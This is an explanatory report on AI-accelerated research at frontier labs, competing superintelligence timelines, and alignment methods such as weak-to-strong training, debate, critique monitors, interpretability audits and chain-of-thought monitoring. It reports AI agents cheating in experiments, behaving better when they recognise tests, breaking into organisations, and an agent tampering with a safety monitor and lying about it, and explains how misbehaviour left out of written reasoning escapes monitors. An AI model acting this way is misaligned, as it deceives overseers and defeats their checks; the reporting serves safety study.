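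METR found that AI was mostly assisting Anthropic's researchers and could not yet make the most important contributions to training by itself, though there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. It saw no evidence that a bottleneck in algorithms, computation or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. This finding is relevant to the dispute about experiments, but METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and it is not confident in its conclusion. Anthropic redacted the detailed analysis.

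### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a step toward a fully automated researcher. OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

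By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day worked by people in its research organisation. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI hasn't shown that this produces 3.1 times as much science. The number of experiments per researcher was also the highest since the company began counting in January 2025, but researchers had many more chips to run them on.

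OpenAI's researchers have kept increasing their use of agents. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per calendar day in October, 11 times the level in May. At OpenAI's list prices, the median researcher used more than $600 of computation a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October.

Success rates are more informative than usage. According to the November update of OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. Some of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over. The rates also vary widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor a training run, 35% of those to launch one, and 25% of those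 to write code for the systems that serve models to users.

When OpenAI asked its researchers where the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra came from, they credited people with all of them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some pretraining researchers said they had worked out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said his idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. The researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* and Infobae report that staff also complained that agents lack research taste and produce sloppy work that someone has to check closely.

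A survey of OpenAI's research staff gives a rough ceiling on the value of coding agents. It asked what they would give up to keep frontier agents for three months, and the median answers were 40% of their team's headcount and, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. If a team of six with agents is as good as a team of ten without them, each person is about 1.7 times as productive. This is far below Anthropic's twelvefold figure, though the companies asked different questions about different models. People tend to answer more carefully when a question asks them to give something up, even hypothetically.

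### Whether OpenAI's models are improving faster

Higher output would be better evidence than heavy use of agents, but OpenAI's figures on output conflict. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) notes that OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of Epoch AI's index. That is only 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch estimates for the industry since late 2024. However, an average over 15 months could hide a recent change. If OpenAI's models gained 14 points a year in the first half of the period, they must have gained nearly 19 a year in the second half to reach that average, about a third faster.

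By contrast, the company's pretraining loss has fallen much faster since February 2026. That looks more like an explosion, but Jakub Pachocki attributes only part of the change to automation. He adds that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models.

Pachocki does expect automation to become more important soon. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* quotes his prediction that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could come "as soon as 2027", because simple ideas in deep learning have often gone unnoticed for years. If he is right, many easy improvements remain, and the model's r could stay high for a while. He cites OpenAI's sudden run of results in mathematics as a precedent, but testing a mathematical proof doesn't require a large training run, so deep learning may not follow the same pattern.

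### Tests from outside the labs

Most benchmarks of research ability use problems with an automatic score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) describes an experiment to test whether agents can do research when success is harder to define. The experimenters used two unpublished AI papers, whose authors wrote down their main research questions. They then gave those questions to frontier agents with thousands of dollars of credit to spend (AI as Normal Technology, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*).

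Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering by themselves, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. Repeating one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar result. This matches what OpenAI's researchers describe, that agents are strong at carrying out a plan but weak at judging what is worth doing. The sample is tiny, and both models are older than GPT-6 Astra.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) that the explosion wasn't visible in the data, and he read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. OpenAI's November figures, which may cover different tasks, now show a clear rise. Cunningham and colleagues have concluded that the feedback loops in AI development are not yet self-sustaining. This is compatible with METR's finding, because a lab can get a large boost from AI assistance while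 its progress still depends on people and new chips.

Others extrapolate the same trends to much more automation. More than 20 researchers, including Pachocki and the neural-network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, warned in a September 2026 paper that the pace of AI could become uncontrollable. They cite tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. METR's time horizons give a similar result if they keep doubling every four months, and both projections have the same weaknesses.

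Mowshowitz goes further, saying that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He quotes Benjamin Todd, who extends Anthropic's figures for the share of work Claude leads and gets near-full automation by the end of 2027. Those figures rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, so almost any curve that fits them will reach 100% soon. But the last part of the work is likely to be the hardest to automate, and a curve fitted to the easiest quarter is little help in predicting when that will happen.

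### How to tell whether progress is compounding

The share of code that AI writes can't show compounding, because it stops at 100% and can reach 100% with little effect on research. If writing code took 30% of a lab's effort and agents reduced that to zero, the lab would work 1.43 times as fast, and better coding agents wouldn't speed it up further.

A doubling of the pace is better evidence, but it isn't compounding either. When a lab goes from using almost no AI in its research to using it everywhere, it gets a one-time boost. In the simple model with r = 1.25, where AI already does everything, the pace rises by only 15% for each doubling of efficiency, so a lab would need five doublings to work twice as fast. Anthropic's jump in a single year is too large to be compounding that slow. It is much more likely to come mainly from the spread of AI assistance, so we can infer very little about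 r from its size.

The most useful measurement would be how quickly the computation needed to reach a fixed result falls over several generations of models. Suppose a lab halves it every eight months. If agents shorten the halving time to four months and it stays there, the lab has had a one-time gain. If successive halvings take eight months, then six, then four and a half, while the lab's staff and its chips for experiments grow no faster than before, the gains are compounding. The last condition matters because a lab could produce the same pattern by buying more chips.

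Such a series would have to be precise. At r = 1.25, each step takes only 13% less time than the one before, and METR's interval for a single change of pace, 1.5 to 2.8, is far too wide for anyone to detect a difference that small. Mild compounding could continue for several generations before anyone could distinguish it from noise, but an r of 2 or more would be obvious fairly soon.

At least one lab already has much of the necessary data. METR saw Anthropic's historical figures for algorithmic efficiency in both pretraining and reinforcement learning, and a METR researcher quoted by Mowshowitz says efficiency gains appear to be a very large part of the acceleration. OpenAI could provide a similar series by publishing its pretraining losses and the compute used to reach each one. To find out whether the benefit from AI is growing, a lab could also withhold its newest agents from randomly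 chosen projects for a few months and repeat the trial with each generation.

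## What each lab says it is building, and by when

The evidence so far is compatible with superintelligence arriving within a few years, in several decades or not at all. Several companies have still stated a goal, and most of them have given a year.

| Company | What it says it is building | When |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Superintelligence, and a "personal AGI" for everyone | Automated AI researcher by March 2028; early superintelligence possibly about the same time |
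| Anthropic | "Powerful AI" | Possibly 2027 |
| Google DeepMind | AGI, then superintelligence | Even chance of AGI by 2028 or 2030, depending on the definition |
| Meta | "Personal superintelligence" | No date, but "in sight" in July 2025 |
| Microsoft | "Humanist superintelligence" | A medical version by late 2027 or 2028 |
| Safe Superintelligence | Safe superintelligence | Between 2030 and 2045 |
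| xAI | AI that helps people understand the universe | Smarter than any one person by 2027, and than everyone together by 2031 |
| Alibaba | Artificial superintelligence | No date |

### OpenAI's targets

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki set two targets for AI that does research. They wanted a system with the skills of a research intern by September 2026 and a fully autonomous researcher, able to run its own projects, by March 2028, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*. OpenAI says that, by its own measurements, it met the first target on time.

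Altman and Pachocki (2026) were more cautious about the second goal in the company plan they published in June. *Built for broad benefit* says that by March 2028 AI systems may do "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research alongside its staff. That is a much easier target. By August the company's agents were already doing 3.1 workdays for every human workday, so OpenAI could arguably have claimed success within months. In September it again named an automated AI researcher as the goal for 2028.

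The dates for superintelligence are less precise. Pachocki said in October 2025 that it was possibly less than a decade away. Altman wrote in September 2024 that it might take "a few thousand days", which would mean between early 2030 and late 2032 if he meant 2,000 to 3,000 days. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he said early versions might be only a couple of years away.

OpenAI has also changed how it describes its purpose. Its charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In the June plan, Altman and Pachocki say that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous, and that they want to give everyone on Earth a personal AGI. OpenAI could build AGI as the charter defines it without automating everything if people keep doing work that AI could do better, but Altman and Pachocki don't explain why employers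 would keep paying people to do that work.

### A wealth fund and a shorter week

OpenAI's answer to that problem, as far as it has one, is in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, a set of economic proposals it released in April 2026. OpenAI calls the proposals "intentionally early and exploratory" and offers research grants of up to $100,000 to people who want to develop them.

The best-known proposal is a Public Wealth Fund, which would invest in AI companies and the wider economy and pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI leaves open where the money would come from, according to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*. The fund would need $8.5 trillion to pay each of about 340 million Americans $1,000 a year from a 4% return. That is about six times the $1.4 trillion that OpenAI had committed to infrastructure by October 2025.

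OpenAI also wants higher capital gains taxes on the wealthy, taxes related to automated labour, and trials of a 32-hour week at full pay. Workers who moved from 40 hours to 32 would have to produce 25% more per hour to keep output the same. Cash assistance and training vouchers would start automatically if indicators of AI's disruption to the labour market crossed a threshold, and stop when conditions improved. Its safety proposals include audits of the most advanced models and a system for reporting near misses.

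Goldman (2026), *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a "New Deal"*, reports mixed reactions to these ideas from outside experts. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI thought the suggestions on auditing and incident reporting were good. Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser, said she had heard most of the ideas in the Senate's AI forums in 2023 and 2024, and that a way to carry them out was missing. The policy researcher Anton Leicht called the document cover for "regulatory nihilism", arguing that changes this large won't happen unless someone spends years fighting for them.

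Calvin also pointed out that Leading the Future, a political group whose biggest donor is OpenAI's president, had been spending money to defeat Alex Bores, the author of New York's AI safety law. Bores supported some of the same policies.

### Anthropic's "powerful AI"

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers the term "powerful AI" because he considers "AGI" imprecise and full of science-fiction associations. According to a journal's summary of his January 2026 essay, *Dario Amodei, The Adolescence of Technology*, such a system would be smarter than top humans in most fields, work by itself for long periods, use digital tools, run as many cooperating copies, and work much faster than people.

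In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million people appearing in about 2027, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. He says powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, but could also be "considerably further out".

Amodei's "country of geniuses" is superintelligence by DeepMind's standard, which is what tens of thousands of experts could do in ten years. If there were 20,000 experts, the country could do the same amount of work in a day and a half at human speed, provided the work could be divided among its inhabitants. Mowshowitz says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence.

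Anthropic has sometimes been more definite about the date. In March 2025 it told the White House that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. As of early December 2026, that looks unlikely based on public evidence. METR found this autumn that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training at Anthropic by itself, and a system smarter than Nobel laureates ought to be able to do that.

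Amodei's recent essays give no new year for when powerful AI will arrive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that progress has been drastically faster since about the summer, and that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability would be valuable. He still thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. In January, according to Semafor, he was asking governments for controls on chip exports to China, research into safe AI and rules on transparency. Since September he has also asked them to help slow the whole industry.

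### Google DeepMind's two bars for AGI

Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, define "AGI" differently. Legg gives a 50% chance of what he calls minimal AGI by 2028, a system that can do the mental tasks people typically can. He expects full AGI, which would cover the most exceptional human achievements, to take several more years.

Hassabis reserves the term for something closer to the second, a system with all the mental abilities of humans. He has suggested testing for it by training a model only on what physicists knew in 1911 and seeing whether it discovers general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. In January 2026 he put the chance of AGI by the end of the decade at 50%. He is forecasting a much harder achievement than Legg is, only two years later, so comparing their percentages alone could wrongly suggest that he is slightly more cautious.

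Genewein and colleagues, including Legg, use the lower bar and say that AGI may be possible "perhaps within the next decade or less". They give no date for superintelligence. They also describe Cognitive Industrialization, which could happen even if frontier models stopped improving. If the computing cost of a fixed workload falls fourfold a year, computation that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Almost anyone could then pay for the kind of mathematical or software project that only a large lab can afford now.

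Their advice to society is more modest than OpenAI's. They want researchers to track how much of AI research is automated and to revise a range of forecasts often. They expect several waves of disruption rather than a single one when AGI arrives.

### Superintelligence with an adjective

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced in an open letter in July 2025 that Meta aimed to build "personal superintelligence", an assistant for each person that knows them well and helps them pursue their own goals. He contrasted this with the plans of unnamed others who wanted to automate all valuable work centrally and have people live on the proceeds. The letter doesn't specify how capable the assistant must be, so nobody could use it to decide whether Meta had succeeded. OpenAI's "personal AGI" now sounds very similar to Meta's goal.

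Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, set out "humanist superintelligence" that November. He wants systems that stay within set limits and tend to specialise in particular problems, such as medicine or clean energy. Microsoft's example is a diagnostic system that solved about 85% of difficult published cases, compared with about 20% for experienced doctors, though the doctors had to work without colleagues, reference books or AI. Suleyman said Microsoft could see a path to medical superintelligence within two to three years. DeepMind's definition would not count a system that excels only in medicine as superintelligence, and would class it with AlphaFold as narrow AI. Microsoft could therefore reach its goal on time without any other lab's forecast being met.

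Ilya Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, announced when it opened in 2024 that superintelligence would be its first and only product. He has raised billions of dollars for it. In November 2025 Sutskever estimated that a system able to learn as well as a person, and then become superhuman, was five to twenty years away. That is one of the most cautious timetables in the industry.

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has the least cautious forecast. He said in January 2026 that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of the year, or in 2027 at the latest, and smarter than all of humanity together by 2030 or 2031. In March 2024 he had predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, so his date has moved back by one to two years.

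In China, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's annual conference in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence. He described three stages, in which AI learns from people, then acts on their behalf, and finally improves itself and surpasses them. He gave no date for the last stage. Alibaba had already committed 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) to cloud and AI infrastructure over three years.

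### What independent forecasters expect

| Forecast | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes a set of conversation, exam and video-game tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI" | One system passes harder tests, including putting together a model car | October 2032 |
| AI Futures Project | AI beats the best humans by at least twice their lead over a typical professional, at nearly every mental task | About 2034 |
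| Forecasting Research Institute experts | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts. Its dates are as of July 2026. The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, the April 2025 scenario in which superintelligence arrives around the end of 2027. The project's date in the table comes from the model it published in December 2025. Its forecasters shortened their timelines again in April 2026.

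The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its experts and a group of superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, in April and May 2026. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100, which puts the chance of AGI by 2050 at roughly 40%, so the date by which it becomes more likely than not is later than 2050. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

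### How much of the gap comes from definitions

Forecasts of when general AI will arrive depend on how it is defined. On Metaculus, about 1,800 people forecast an easier kind and about 1,900 a harder kind, and the two median dates are four years apart.

DeepMind's leaders and Metaculus forecasters give similar dates when they define AGI similarly. Legg's minimal AGI and Metaculus's weakly general AI are both fairly low bars, and both have a median forecast of 2028. Hassabis's date of 2030 is close to the 2032 forecast for Metaculus's harder version, though his test is more difficult than assembling a model car, which is one of the tasks Metaculus requires.

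Differences in definition explain much less of Amodei's date. He describes a system at least as impressive as the one the Forecasting Research Institute asked about, and says it could arrive about twenty years earlier. The institute's definition is stricter in one respect, because it requires success in *every* non-physical occupation. A system that surpassed the best people in 490 of 500 occupations but was mediocre in the other ten would fail the institute's test but could still meet Amodei's. Because current models are so uneven, this difference could account for several years of the gap.

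Some of the remaining difference comes from comparing different kinds of statement. Suppose a forecaster gives powerful AI a 15% chance of arriving by January 2028 and a 50% chance by 2040. In January 2026 she can truthfully say that it may be only two years away, and newspapers will report that she expects it in 2028. Amodei's January essay makes this kind of claim about what may happen. Anthropic's March 2025 statement instead said that it *expected* powerful AI by early 2027, and OpenAI has given targets.

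The gap can't be divided precisely among its causes, partly because wording alone can move people's answers by ten years or more, as the 2023 survey of AI researchers showed. But a large disagreement remains after these allowances, mostly about whether AI will speed up its own development. Amodei thinks it has begun to, and the AI Futures Project builds its forecasts around that feedback. Someone who expects the feedback to be weak has little reason to accept a date in the 2020s for anything as capable as Amodei's "country of geniuses".

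### Whether the predictions serve the companies

Companies that predict superintelligence also need investors to believe in it. Altman said in October 2025 that OpenAI would eventually need hundreds of billions of dollars in annual revenue to support its infrastructure plans. No one would lend that much to a company that expected its product to improve slowly. xAI raised $20 billion in its latest funding round, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

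Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that when Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Anthropic was leading the race, preparing to sell shares to the public and describing a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf thinks that even if Amodei is sincere, a company in that position should not be the one to decide how fast the industry moves.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of hype, and replies that the company has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. His newest example is delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He says US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. If Anthropic led by three months, six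 weeks would be nearly half of its lead. OpenAI likewise says that its September pause in training came "at a real competitive cost".

The sharpest reply, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, argues that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay because only the company saw the original start date. Anthropic had already disclosed the delay to investors in October as a business risk, then presented it as safety leadership eleven days after its shares began trading. The shares rose about 7% that morning, although index funds also had to buy them that day. The blogger still believes Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. He also mentions a longer delay, from February to June 2026, when Anthropic held back Mythos.

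These delays are reasonable evidence that the companies take the dangers seriously, but much weaker evidence of when they expect powerful AI. A company that expected it in 2040 would still have good reason to stop thieves from copying its current model.

A financial interest doesn't make a forecast wrong, either. The labs can see unreleased models and internal data that outsiders can't, and when METR gained access to Anthropic's, it found more acceleration than its own staff had expected. It makes sense to give more weight to what the labs can document than to what their leaders predict, and to check the predictions as they fall due. By its own assessment, OpenAI built its AI research intern on schedule, but Musk's prediction for 2025 was wrong.

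Legg's forecast is the hardest to explain as fundraising, because he had no AI company to promote when he formed it. In 2009, the year before he co-founded DeepMind, he wrote that for the previous ten years he had expected roughly human-level AI by about 2025. That date seems to have been at least a little too early.

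## How labs plan to keep superintelligent systems aligned

Developers of a superintelligent system will need some way to tell whether it is doing what they want. Today they train a chatbot partly by asking people to compare its answers, then rewarding the kind people prefer. This works as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) describes a future assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. People could not reliably judge whether the code followed their instructions, whether it was safe to run, or whether the assistant was being honest about it. At 200 lines an hour, an engineer would need two and a half working years just to read the code.

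Alignment is the problem of getting a model to pursue what its trainers intend. When trainers can't follow a model's work, it may learn to produce work that only looks right to them. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) distinguishes goal alignment, which is whether a model tries to do the task it has been given, from value alignment, which is whether it keeps to broad principles when instructions are unclear or the situation is new. For example, an assistant asked to reduce a company's tax bill shows goal alignment by working on that task, and value alignment by not inventing expenses even though nobody told it not to.

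Value alignment is harder because developers can reward honesty only in the situations they include in training, and a more capable model will encounter many others. During the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents kept to a learned limit against manipulating people but broke others.

### The Superalignment team

OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment in July 2023 to work on this problem. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led it, and OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a person and use it to align stronger systems, all within four years. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after creating it. Leike complained publicly that safety had come second to new products, then joined Anthropic, which now pursues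 a similar plan.

The team's best-known experiment is the one by Burns and colleagues. Nobody could test how well people supervise a superhuman model, so they had a weak model supervise a strong one. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, which it did with many mistakes. Then they trained a much larger model on those labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to find out how well it could do with perfect supervision. They measured success as

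share of the gap recovered = (S − W) / (C − W)

where W is the weak supervisor's accuracy, S is the accuracy of the strong model it trained and C is the strong model's accuracy with correct labels. If these are 60%, 75% and 90%, the strong model has recovered half the gap.

| Task | Share of the gap recovered | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tests | About half, with GPT-4 as the student and a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers (nearly 80%) |
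| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the weakest supervisors, over 40% when the two models were close in size | Training intermediate models in between |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10% | Extra training without labels |

Burns and colleagues think the student beat its teacher because it had already learned how to do many of the tasks in pretraining, so the teacher's labels only had to show it which task to do. Larger students also copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes. But results were weakest for predicting people's preferences, the task closest to how developers align chatbots now. When the student was much more capable than its teacher, it often improved at first and then got worse as it learned the teacher's errors. The researchers could tell when to stop training only because they had the correct answers, which nobody will have for a task that no person can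 check.

GPT-4 had also been trained on a lot of text by people who were good at these tasks. A superhuman model may have knowledge that appears in no human text, which could be harder to draw out. It will also have learned a lot about how people make mistakes, so it may easily give the answer a person would give instead of the right one. The experiment did not test a model that had any reason to mislead its supervisor.

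Later theory gives some idea of when the method should work. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) finds that the main limits come from the weak model and from what the training rewards. The weak model must be both accurate and well calibrated, meaning that when it is 70% sure, it is right about 70% of the time.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave the same problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Jengar (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* that they recovered 97% of the gap in five days, while human researchers recovered 23% in seven. The work took about 800 agent-hours and $18,000. This is a very large improvement on the benchmark, but it doesn't make the benchmark a closer match to supervising a superintelligence.

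### Using AI to check AI

Weak-to-strong training is meant to produce good behaviour despite poor supervision. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also want to improve the supervision itself, by having AI systems help people judge work they could not judge alone. Researchers usually call this scalable oversight.

One version is debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed at OpenAI in 2018. Suppose a model has written a 100,000-line payroll program and claims that it always pays people correctly. A second model, the critic, is rewarded for finding real faults and disputes the claim. The human judge asks the first model to divide the program in half and state exactly what each half does, and the critic has to say which statement is false. They keep dividing the disputed half in the same way until, after 17 rounds, they are arguing about a single line. The judge could never have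 reviewed the whole program but can see that this line counts overtime twice. If the critic had invented the fault, it would eventually have had to make a claim about a single line, and the judge could see that the claim was false.

Debate should favour the honest side because an honest critic needs to find only one place where a false claim about the program breaks down. It works less well when a fault has no single location. A research plan can consist of reasonable steps and still be a waste of time, so dividing it up would not reveal a bad step to show the judge. Two copies of the same model may also miss the same fault, or learn that they both do better by cooperating against the judge.

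A simpler version is critique, in which one model reviews another's work without a debate. Chen, Wen and Kirchner used critique in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study Anthropic published in August 2026. Their AI agents had to describe each experiment in writing before running it. One monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, and another compared the code with the description and rejected the experiment if the two differed in any important way. An agent that later changed its code had to get approval again.

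### Automating the research

Chen and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do useful alignment research with little human help. They asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten known faults in small open models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and claims that a source doesn't support. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent would propose a training method, train the model on one chip for about half an hour, receive a score and post the result for the others to read.

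Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much it closed the gap between the model's original performance and a perfect one. For example, a method that raised a model's honesty from 60% to 94% would close 85% of the gap. Each fault had three to five tests, and they combined the scores with a geometric mean so that an agent couldn't do well by neglecting one test. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two tests and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 63%, but the geometric mean is 43%.

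The agents found methods that reduced all ten faults. The methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. In simulated conversations designed to provoke the faults, the models almost always behaved better than before.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%. The agents cost about $4 an hour each, while the researchers earned $150.

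The comparison is unfair to the human researchers, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans could not revise an idea after seeing its score, while the agents' best result came from about 150 scored attempts, some of which were bound to be lucky. It is more useful to compare agents that began with a human idea to agents that chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, so the agents didn't seem to need human guidance on these problems.

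The fixes may have made the models worse at following precise instructions. The winning method lowered the model's score on this skill in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. These drops passed the study's check for lost ability because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. A separate monitor also confirmed that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, none of which produced a result that the study reported. But Chen and colleagues say the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

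The study's largest limitation is that every fault already had a test. Superintelligent systems may have faults that nobody has seen, and an agent would have no score to improve for those. Agents also have too little time to study faults that are slow to appear. In 48 hours, an agent can complete at most 96 half-hour training runs. If a fault appeared only after a model had worked on a task for three days, the agent could not finish checking even one attempt to fix it. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get.

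### Looking inside the model

Every method described so far judges a model by its behaviour, and a model that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over. Interpretability researchers instead study the activity inside the network to work out what the model is representing and why it acts as it does.

Anthropic relies on interpretability more openly than its rivals. Amodei says whether developers lose control of a model depends partly on how well they can see what it is doing. In April 2025 he set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

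Some evidence suggests that audits can work. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams could examine the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only talk to the model, and it failed. However, the teams knew there was something to find, and the training data contained clues that could be found without studying the model's internal activity.

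Anthropic has since used interpretability to examine models before release. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, it found internal patterns linked to the model recognizing that it was being tested. When researchers suppressed some of these patterns, the model misbehaved more often, which suggests that ordinary tests had made it look somewhat better behaved than it was.

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team became less hopeful about one of the field's main tools, which breaks a model's activity into features that people can name. A much simpler detector was better at spotting harmful requests. Pachocki compares interpretability to neuroscience because in both, researchers can explain small mechanisms without fully understanding what the whole system does.

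Current audits can also miss serious problems. After Anthropic's models broke into real organisations during cybersecurity tests, the company said its pre-release auditing had not revealed misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for that behaviour, which should help if the same problem recurs, but it says a model's most worrying behaviour remains difficult to find before release.

### Reading a model's reasoning

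OpenAI has relied mainly on chain-of-thought monitoring, in which one model reads the reasoning that another writes before answering. OpenAI tries to reward a model's results without rewarding or punishing its reasoning, because a model penalised for writing that it meant to cheat could learn to cheat without writing it down. OpenAI hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users mainly to avoid pressure to train that reasoning to look good.

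OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Monitorability should be highest on hard tasks, because a model that needs to write out its reasoning to carry out a plan can't easily hide the plan. Consistent with this, Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that when a task required written reasoning, the models of the time struggled to get past a monitor without considerable help.

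In September 2026 Pachocki reported that OpenAI's ability to rely on this method was "progressively diminishing", although it remained critical for studying GPT-6 Astra and related models. One reason he gives is that models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise those messages, which makes it harder to keep the reasoning free of training pressure. He adds that models are getting better at controlling their reasoning, and that better pretraining lets them do more without writing anything down. Astra's high ARC-AGI-3 score with its reasoning effort set to none may be an example, though the model was still able to take notes.

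A better monitor can do little about misbehaviour that a model leaves out of its written reasoning. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of the misbehaviour that does appear there. If 99% of the model's misbehaviour appears, the monitor catches 94% of the total. If that share drops to 60%, the monitor catches 57%, and even a perfect monitor would catch only 60%. The developer might not notice the drop, because the number of alerts would also fall if the model were behaving better.

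Pachocki thinks researchers may be able to solve these problems. OpenAI is working on monitors that can also read a model's internal activity, and on training models to admit what they have done wrong. But models are still not reliably honest about their past actions. In October, OpenAI said that an Astra agent had interfered with a safety monitor and lied about it, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026).

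### Google DeepMind's two lines of defence

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025) describes how such methods might fit together. The first step is to try to build an aligned model, mainly through AI-assisted oversight. Ideally, this oversight would let people give the feedback they would give if they understood the model's reasons for an answer as well as the model does.

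The other line of defence is for cases where this fails. Developers would treat the model as a possibly dishonest employee, giving it only the access it needs, monitoring its actions and reviewing risky ones before they take effect. A bank similarly requires two signatures on a large payment, whether or not it trusts its staff. These precautions are easier to apply to a model near human level than to one whose actions no reviewer understands, so the two lines of defence depend on each other.

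DeepMind also assumes that AI capabilities won't jump suddenly relative to the computation and research that go into them. If so, developers could learn from each model before building a much stronger one. If AI takes over the research, though, ten years of gradual progress could happen in one. The steps between models would be no larger, but people would have far less time to study each model.

DeepMind updated its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025 to cover models that might interfere with people's ability to direct them or shut them down. It also extended its safety reviews from public releases to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. A lab would use such models to build their successors, possibly long before making the original models available to the public.

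### Making a case before training

These reviews involve a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, which require the developer to show that a system is safe rather than requiring critics to prove that it is dangerous.

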